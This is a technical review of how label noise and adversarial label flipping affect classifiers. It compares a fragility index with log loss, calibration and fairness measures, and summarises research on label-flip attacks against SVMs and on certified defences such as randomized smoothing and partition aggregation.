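Suppose half of a population has a 0.9 probability of being positive and the other half has a 0.1 probability. A model learns these probabilities from plenty of data, with the training labels flipped at three different rates. The table shows its results on clean test data.

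| Flip rate in training | Scores of the two groups | Accuracy | AUC | FI at τ = 0 | Log loss | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.182 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.146 | 0.350 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.66, 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.073 | 0.482 | 0.24 |

Accuracy and AUC do not get worse, and FI appears to improve. Log loss (the average logistic loss on test cases) and the gap between confidence and accuracy get worse, as they should, because the probabilities have become wrong.

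Flipping test labels has the opposite effect on FI. A model that scored every truly positive case 0.90 and every truly negative case 0.10 would have an FI of zero on clean labels. With balanced classes and a tenth of the test labels flipped, its FI would be 0.182.

Rescaling the scores on clean validation data before calculating FI largely solves the problem of scale. Another experiment in the paper compared five kinds of model on artificial data after temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant. Logistic regression had the best FI, 0.194, and the boosting program LightGBM had the worst, 0.210. The five models ranked in the same order by FI as by accuracy and AUC. The differences in FI were small, since each model's FI typically varied by about 0.05 between runs.

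### The choice of target

FI never rises as the target τ increases, but it can fall faster for some models than for others. Suppose two models score every positive 0.60. Model E scores 98% of the negatives 0.10 and the other 2% 1.00, so its ranking errors are −0.50 and 0.40. Model F scores 70% of the negatives 0.40 and the rest 0.80, so its errors are −0.20 and 0.20.

| | AUC | FI at τ = 0 | FI at τ = 0.2 |
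|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0.98 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| Model F | 0.70 | 0.236 | 0 |

E looks less fragile at a target of zero, but F has a perfect score at a target of 0.2 because none of its errors exceeds 0.2. Cui and colleagues also allow the target to be a multiple of a model's own average ranking error, but then two models may have different targets, which makes their FIs hard to compare. A fixed target of zero is easier to interpret.

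### Log loss and calibration error

Log loss also penalizes confident mistakes, and it works for any model that produces probabilities. Its expected value is lowest when the probabilities are correct, so pulling correct probabilities towards 0.5 doesn't improve it. But a single extreme score can dominate log loss. For example, lowering a positive case's score from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to that case's loss, while changing its ranking errors by less than 0.01.

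Calibration error compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes and does not measure how well a model separates the classes. If half of all cases are positive, a model that gives every case a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. A calibrated model can also make confident mistakes, since one in a hundred of the cases it rightly scores 0.99 will be negative. These mistakes raise FI even though no model using the same features could do better.

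Cui and colleagues acknowledge that FI and calibration can conflict. Moderating an overconfident model's scores improves both, but if the model is already calibrated or underconfident, the same change still improves FI by lowering it while making calibration worse. A model trained on flipped labels with plenty of data is underconfident. One that has memorized its labels is often overconfident, so FI is more likely to agree with the other measures in that case. In a flipping test, AUC and log loss together cover ranking and confidence, and FI after rescaling can add information about the largest ranking errors.

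### Costs in a simulated clinic

Cui and colleagues also asked whether FI-based models would save a clinic money. In their simulation, patients with low scores are automatically labeled "no disease", those with high scores are automatically labeled "disease", and a person reviews everyone in between. A review costs 1 and a correct automatic decision costs nothing.

If the predicted probabilities are correct, the best cut-offs can be calculated from the losses. Suppose a missed case has a loss of 20, a false alarm 5 and a review 1. For a patient with probability p of heart disease, an automatic "no" has an expected loss of 20p, which is less than 1 when p is below 0.05. An automatic "yes" has an expected loss of 5(1 − p), which is less than 1 when p is above 0.8. A review is the best choice for patients between those values.

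The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels. They set the cost of a false alarm at 4, 8 or 12, and the cost of a missed case at 2 to 10 times that. They used half of the test patients to choose each model's cut-offs and the other half to measure its costs. They compared five methods: ordinary training, the two FI-based variants, XGBoost and symmetric cross-entropy. One of the FI-based variants had the lowest cost at almost every cost ratio, and both had lower costs than ordinary training throughout. The Wasserstein variant tended to do better when mistakes had lower costs, and the KL variant when missed cases cost much more than false alarms. People reviewed 28–43% of patients on average when a false alarm cost 4, and 60–71% when it cost 12.

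These savings don't show that a lower FI reduces costs. Each model had its own cut-offs, so squeezing its scores together would lower its FI without changing any decision. The savings must come from a better ordering of patients, especially among the highest and lowest scores. The paper proves that cost and FI agree when one model scores positives higher and negatives lower than another across a range of thresholds. But the proof covers targets close to the worse model's largest error, while the experiments used a target of zero. Choosing the cut-offs also required about 230 patients with clean labels, which a hospital with unreliable records might not have.

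### Medical images without added flips

For neural networks, Cui and colleagues turned the Wasserstein variant into a penalty on the differences between the class weights in the last layer. They tested it with ResNet-18, an image network, on nine medical image datasets from MedMNIST, averaging ten runs on each. They didn't flip any labels in these tests, so the results concern ordinary performance.

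The FI-trained network had higher accuracy than the ordinarily trained one on seven datasets, lower AUC on eight and lower FI on eight. With 1,080 training images of retinas in five classes, accuracy rose from 0.489 to 0.505, AUC fell from 0.716 to 0.703 and FI fell from 2.42 to 1.65. One would expect an FI above 1 when some pairs of classes have nearly the same average scores. With 165,466 training images of tissue in eight classes, accuracy fell slightly from 0.651 to 0.644, AUC hardly changed and FI fell only from 0.153 to 0.151.

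Cui and colleagues report a notable improvement in log loss across the collection, but log loss was slightly worse on both of these datasets (1.264 against 1.254 for the retinas and 0.987 against 0.984 for the tissue). The FI-trained network also needed 43% more passes through the training data on average.

With more than two classes, FI is the average over all ordered pairs of classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The paper gives an example in which comparing one class with all the others pooled together reverses the order of two classifiers. One of the two pooled classes was 49 times as large as the other, so pooling hid most of one classifier's errors on the smaller one. A drawback of equal weights is that the whole index is infinite if the average ranking error is above the target for even one pair of classes.

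### A limit on the damage from flipped labels

One of the paper's results deals with flipped labels directly. Take a linear classifier produced by the Wasserstein variant with the logistic loss, and calculate its average training loss twice, with the flipped labels and with the true ones. The two losses differ by at most

φ × k* × (share of labels flipped),

where k* is the k that training reached and φ is the length of the longest feature vector in the training set.

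With two classes, this is because flipping a case's label changes its logistic loss by exactly the size of its raw score. At a raw score of 2.2, for example, the loss is 0.1 with one label and 2.3 with the other. Training keeps the length of the weight vector at or below k*, so no raw score is larger in size than φk*. Only the flipped cases contribute to the difference between the two average losses. If φ is 5, k* is 0.4 and 10% of the labels are flipped, these averages differ by at most 0.2.

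The result is correct but limited. It compares the same model under two sets of labels, so it can't show how much better the model would have been if trained on the true labels. It covers the loss on the training cases, not accuracy or AUC on new ones. The same argument works for any linear classifier if k* is replaced by the length of its weight vector, so ordinary training with a strong penalty on large weights has a similar guarantee. A small gap doesn't mean the classifier has learned anything, since one with all weights at zero has no gap.

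A separate theorem shows that, with balanced classes and the logistic loss, FI is at most k*/2 at a target that depends on the training loss. In simulations with 200 training cases, the median FI was between 56% and 88% of this limit, depending on how loose the loss target was. With a target 40% above the ordinary training loss, however, k* and FI were both 0 in 12 of the 50 runs, as they are for a classifier that learns nothing.

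### Evidence from other researchers

Nearly all the published evidence for FI comes from the people who proposed it. The later paper's five authors were all among the ten who wrote the original. In the abstract of that paper, Yang and colleagues state that classifiers selected by FI "always improve the robustness" compared with those selected by other measures. The results on the eight datasets don't support a claim that strong, since the model with the lowest FI was often less accurate and worse at ranking.

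*Iterative Robust Satisficing* (2026) applies the same idea, robust satisficing, to neural networks. Its tests include images with many rare classes and groups that share misleading features. These tests may support robust satisficing as a way to train models, but they don't evaluate the ranking index.

For the heart data, Cui and colleagues report accuracy, AUC and FI but not log loss or calibration error. An independent repeat of the experiment could add both, along with FI calculated after rescaling every model on the same clean patients.

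## Random flips compared with flips that have a target

A random flipping test averages results over different choices of which labels to flip. In a training set of 1,000 cases, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to flip 50 labels. A test with 100 repeats samples 100 of them, and nearly all random choices spread the errors across the whole dataset. Real errors often cluster, as they did among the letters in RVL-CDIP, and someone attacking a classifier would choose the labels that do the most harm. In either case, the same number of wrong labels can harm the classifier far more than random flips do.

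### How much accuracy a set number of flips can cost

With two classes and plenty of data, random flips at any rate below one half do not reduce an ideal learner's accuracy. If the flips are instead placed where they do the most harm, its accuracy can fall by up to two percentage points for every 1% of labels changed.

To see why, suppose someone changes a share w of all labels, in any pattern. Any rule's error rate on the altered labels is within w of its true error rate, because only the changed labels can make a difference. If the best rule has a true error rate of e, its error rate on the altered labels is at most e + w. The rule with the fewest mistakes on the altered labels does at least as well there, so a learner that picks it gets a true error rate of at most e + 2w.

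Targeted flips can reach this limit. If 10% of cases belong to a kind that is always positive, relabelling just over half of them as negative changes slightly more than 5% of all labels. The learner then marks the whole kind negative and loses 10 percentage points of accuracy. The limit applies to a learner that has unlimited data and minimizes mistakes, so models that learn from a few hundred cases or use a smooth loss can lose more.

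### Flips inside one subgroup

Besides random flips, Jackson and colleagues tested what they call biased noise. In each of their 15 datasets, they picked one subgroup, such as people in poverty in the hypertension data, and flipped labels at a rate of 30% in that group only, mainly in one direction. In the hypertension data, only positive labels changed. The subgroups contain 19% to 33% of the rows, so the overall rate was about 7%. That figure may be too high for some datasets, because it is based on 30% of all the subgroup's rows, including those in the class whose labels stayed the same.

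ResNet's AUC fell by 4.4% on average, about as much as it did with 30–40% of all labels flipped at random. On the hypertension data, CatBoost's accuracy also dropped much more with biased noise than with random noise at the same overall rate.

Flips in one group can lower AUC without changing accuracy. For example, suppose that a quarter of a population belongs to a subgroup. Half of the people inside the subgroup, and half of those outside it, have a 0.25 probability of having a disease, and the rest have a 0.05 probability. Doctors wrongly record 30% of the healthy people in the subgroup as ill, which changes about 6.4% of all labels.

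| Group | True class probability | Class probability in the altered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup, higher risk | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Subgroup, lower risk | 0.05 | 0.335 |
| Everyone else, higher risk | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Everyone else, lower risk | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A model that learns the altered probabilities perfectly still marks everyone negative, so its accuracy stays at 85%. Its AUC falls from 0.696 to 0.623 because it ranks low-risk people in the subgroup above high-risk people outside it. Random flips at the same rate would change neither number. If a clinic could examine only the quarter of people with the highest scores, it would examine everyone in the subgroup and nobody else. It would find 25% of all ill people, compared with about 42% using the original ranking.

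Fairness measures detect this kind of harm. Equality of opportunity compares the true positive rates of two groups, and equalized odds also compares their false positive rates. Jackson and colleagues found that biased noise widened the gap in equality of opportunity by 0.216 on average. The gap in equalized odds grew by 0.254 for ResNet but by only 0.037 for TabTransformer, a neural network for tabular data.

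ResNet's fairness gaps widened considerably on the income and public health coverage datasets, while its AUC barely moved. On the data about deaths in hospital, AUC fell sharply and the fairness gaps stayed fairly stable, so neither kind of measure can replace the other.

The unemployment dataset is the clearest case of a problem that accuracy doesn't show. With biased noise, accuracy stayed at about 97%, but logistic regression's gap in equality of opportunity rose from about 0.16 to about 0.79. Only about 3.5% of the people in this dataset are positive cases, so accuracy could fall very little. Two transformer models had near-zero gaps on clean labels, but this may not mean they were fair, because a model that finds no unemployed people in either group also has no gap.

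Some of the increases may be smaller than they sound. The benchmark's summary highlights a 700% rise in one fairness gap for the MLP on this dataset, but a rise from 0.01 to 0.08 would also be 700%.

Accuracy is just as uninformative when the flips hit one rare class. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars in a set of about 9,600. Accuracy stayed at 87.6% over three runs, but the model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars.

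Jackson and colleagues also tested models that train under a fairness constraint, specifying for each one the feature that the noise depended on. One of them, FairEG, lost only 0.8–3.6% of its AUC, but its AUC on clean labels was already 24% below CatBoost's. Another, FairRS, lost 4.6% of its AUC, and its gap in equalized odds more than tripled. A constraint helped only when it covered the group whose labels were wrong.

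More complicated patterns gave similar results. When labels flipped only for people in two groups at once, accuracy hardly changed, but the fairness gaps could be large. In data on colleges, this overlap made up 6.5% of the rows, and raising its flip rate from 10% to 40% more than tripled the equalized odds gap for colleges with many veterans. When labels flipped for people in either of two groups, the errors affected far more rows and also lowered accuracy, by about 4% on the income data.

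The choice of model also depends on the kind of noise. Boosting performed more consistently under random flips. With biased noise, the best run of FT Transformer had a higher AUC than the best run of XGBoost on 10 of 13 datasets, and its average drop in AUC was a third smaller. If the two models were equally good, one of them would still have the higher AUC on at least 10 of the 13 datasets about 9% of the time, so this evidence is only suggestive.

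FT Transformer also depended more on its settings. Its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.2%, compared with 2.03% for XGBoost, and its average run lost more than XGBoost's. Jackson and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the transformer can give less weight to a feature when the labels linked to it are unreliable, whereas boosting keeps splitting on that feature.

### Ambiguous cases and clear-cut cases

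People mislabel ambiguous cases more often than obvious ones. These errors fall near the boundary between classes and are usually less harmful than the same number of errors on clear-cut cases. Suppose a tenth of all cases have a 0.6 probability of being positive, and all their labels flip. The best rule for the flipped labels marks these cases negative, so accuracy on them, measured against the original labels, drops from 60% to 40%, and overall accuracy drops by 2 points. If the probability were 0.99, accuracy on them would drop from 99% to 1%, and overall accuracy by 9.8 points.

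Oyen and colleagues also concluded that, for any number of classes, flips do the most damage when they hit cases whose true class is far more likely than any other. They tested this with a small neural network on artificial points in a plane, flipping labels in several patterns. Flips far from the class boundaries lowered accuracy significantly even when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong, rates at which uniform noise did little harm.

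Their tests on photographs used a milder pattern. They chose which labels to flip based on how much each image looked like the average image of other classes. For comparison, they also flipped labels between similar classes regardless of the individual image. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images when labels could flip to two similar classes. All four training methods are meant to resist label noise. Co-Teaching gives some training examples more weight than others.

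| Method | 20% wrong, by class | 20% wrong, by image | 40% wrong, by class | 40% wrong, by image | 60% wrong, by class | 60% wrong, by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanLab | 88.89 | 88.47 | 86.27 | 84.30 | 73.06 | 56.90 |
| MixUp | 90.45 | 89.85 | 86.33 | 78.30 | 64.29 | 53.59 |
| Co-Teaching | 88.12 | 87.24 | 71.31 | 67.77 | 43.33 | 35.09 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 86.62 | 87.65 | 82.71 | 77.70 | 42.86 | 33.65 |

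With 20% of labels flipped, the pattern of flips changed the result by about one point at most. When flips depended on the image, the drop was 2 to 8 points larger at 40% and 8 to 16 points larger at 60%. On CIFAR-100, with the same two-class spread, it was about 3 to 10 points larger at 40%.

The order reversed when 60% of labels were wrong and all the flips from a class went to a single other class. MixUp then classified 41.75% of images correctly with image-dependent flips and only 12.27% with flips by class. Above 50%, flips by class make the wrong label more common than the correct one throughout the class, whereas image-dependent flips leave the labels in some parts of the class mostly correct.

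### Flips chosen by an adversary

In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) looked for the set of label flips that an attacker with a fixed budget could use to give an SVM trained on the altered labels the highest loss on test data. Finding the best set is impractical, so they used an approximation and compared it with flipping labels at random, flipping the cases nearest the SVM's boundary first, and flipping the furthest cases first.

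In one artificial example, an SVM that can draw curved boundaries had an error rate of 3.2% with the original 100 training labels. With 20 of those labels flipped, the error rate was 4.0% after random flips, 3.5% after flipping the nearest cases, 26.5% after flipping the furthest and 32.4% with the chosen flips.

They then measured how many labels had to change before an SVM did no better than random guessing on a balanced test set. The table shows their results averaged over ten real datasets, each with 300 training cases.

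| Which labels flip | Linear SVM | SVM with curved boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest the boundary first | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Random | 42.5% | 31.9% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 26.6% | 19.7% |
| Chosen by the attack | 26.0% | 12.6% |

For linear SVMs, the attack needed about three-fifths as many flips as random noise, and flipping the furthest cases worked almost as well. For the more flexible SVMs, the attack needed about two-fifths as many flips as random noise. The flexible SVMs were easier to attack on every dataset except one, where both kinds of SVM took almost the same number of flips. The flexible SVMs became harder to attack as the training set grew. With 100 training cases, flipping 8% of the labels was enough on average.

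Xiao and colleagues used one fixed setting for the penalty on large weights. On one dataset, randomly flipping only 11.6% of labels reduced the flexible SVM to guessing, which suggests that the setting suited it poorly. Careful tuning might have made it less fragile. They also attacked an SVM designed to withstand random label noise, and it still performed badly. A good score on a random flipping test is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can resist an attacker.

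*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines training shared among many computers, one of which an attacker controls. The attacker can change labels but not features, and can choose new flips in each round of training. With only 5% of labels altered, the attack could lower accuracy or make training unstable, and it did more harm than a similar number of random flips. It could also do more harm when the attacker had access to more of the data than when the attacker could flip a larger share of a small part. Because the attacker can see the model throughout training, the results describe a worse situation than a one-off corruption of a dataset.

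### Certificates from random flips

A model that withstands one attack may fail against a better one, but a certificate proves that no choice of up to r label flips can change a particular prediction. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) obtained such certificates by using random flips as a defence.

Their classifier is defined by a vote:

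1. Take the training labels, some of which an attacker may already have changed.
2. Flip each label at random with probability q, train a model and note which class it predicts for the test case.
3. Repeat this over all the possible random flips and predict the class that wins the most votes.
4. Use the winner's share of the vote, p, to work out how many changed labels could not overturn the result.

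The last step compares the original training set with one in which the attacker has changed r labels. The random flips turn each set into a probability distribution over possible labellings, and the two distributions overlap heavily. The KL divergence between them is r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q).

The attacker wins by bringing the vote for the original class down to one half. That requires the two distributions to differ at least as much as a fair coin differs from a coin that lands heads with probability p. The KL divergence between those coins is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). The prediction is therefore safe as long as

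r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) < −½ ln(4p(1 − p)).

| Winner's share of the vote | Safe flips at q = 0.1 | Safe flips at q = 0.3 | Safe flips at q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 99% | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| 99.9999% | 3 | 18 | 76 |

More random noise protects against more flips for the same vote margin, but it also makes the individual models worse, so the votes become closer. The best noise level, q, depends on the data. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that harder problems needed less noise.

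The table also shows why training a thousand models isn't enough for this procedure. A thousand votes can't establish that the winner's share is 99.9999%. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead fitted a linear model by least squares on features that another model had already learned. Its score for a test case is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the features, so the researchers could calculate a guaranteed lower limit on the winner's share without drawing any random labels. When q is small, this limit has to be extremely close to 1. By the formula, surviving 23 flips at q = 0.0001 requires the losing side's share to be below 10⁻¹⁸⁴, so the calculation needs high-precision arithmetic.

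Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier gets right and whose predictions no attack of a given size can change. With the defence, a classifier trained on 1,800 images of dogs and fish had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips. Without it, 23 or fewer well-chosen flips could change the prediction for more than 99% of the test images. The defended classifier's certified accuracy stayed above 50% until the attacker could flip more than 5% of the labels.

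On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips and stayed above 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing, up to 427 flips (0.9% of the labels). The defense lowers accuracy even without an attack. At telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the defended classifier was 94.5% accurate, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network.

### Larger and more realistic guarantees

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced a simpler vote. The method splits the training data into separate parts without looking at the labels, trains one model on each part and takes the majority prediction. Each label belongs to one part, so a flip can change at most one vote. If the winning class has 601 votes and the runner-up has 250, any 175 flips can at most narrow the vote to 426 to 425, so the result can't change.

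This count assumes that a single flip always changes a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many flips each model can withstand and combine the results. On CIFAR-10, ten models protected half of the correctly classified test images against 219 flips. With a thousand models, each trained on a thousandth of the data, the figure was 173 flips.

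They also certified a single model trained on all the data, which kept some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels. An earlier test of the voting method could certify nothing beyond 500 flips. In their experiments, one model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same kind. Splitting the data makes guarantees easier to prove but may make the classifier weaker.

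These results are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training has a simple mathematical description. For networks of ordinary size they are approximate, though the approximation improves with width. The single-model result on CIFAR-10 also relies on a strong penalty on large weights, which limits the influence of each training case and can lower accuracy on clean data.

The certificates described so far let the attacker choose different flips for each test case. A real attacker has to choose one set of flips for all of them, so certified accuracy can be far below the accuracy under an actual attack. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, using networks that classify items linked in a graph. On one dataset with 20% of the labels open to attack, they could not guarantee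 any prediction when the flips could differ between test cases. When the same flips applied to the whole test set, they could guarantee more than 40% of predictions for every network they compared.

The network that looked best also depended on the attacker. On the same data with a 10% budget, the network with the highest certified accuracy case by case did not have the most safe predictions under a single attack. But there were only 20 labelled training cases, so budgets of 10% and 20% mean two and four flips. The calculation becomes too slow beyond a few hundred labels, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoided this problem only for the case-by-case version.

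All four methods certify predicted classes, which gives a lower limit on accuracy. None of them certifies AUC, because a case can move in the ranking without changing its predicted class.

The smoothing argument could in principle extend to rankings, because it works for any yes-or-no outcome of training, including whether a given positive case scores above a given negative one. With least squares, the difference between two scores is also a weighted sum of the training labels, so the same calculation would apply. But a test set with 1,000 cases of each class has a million pairs to certify. The majority votes might also be inconsistent, putting case A above B, B above C and C above A. And if the attacker could choose new flips for each pair, the guaranteed AUC would probably be far below the lowest AUC that any single attack could cause.
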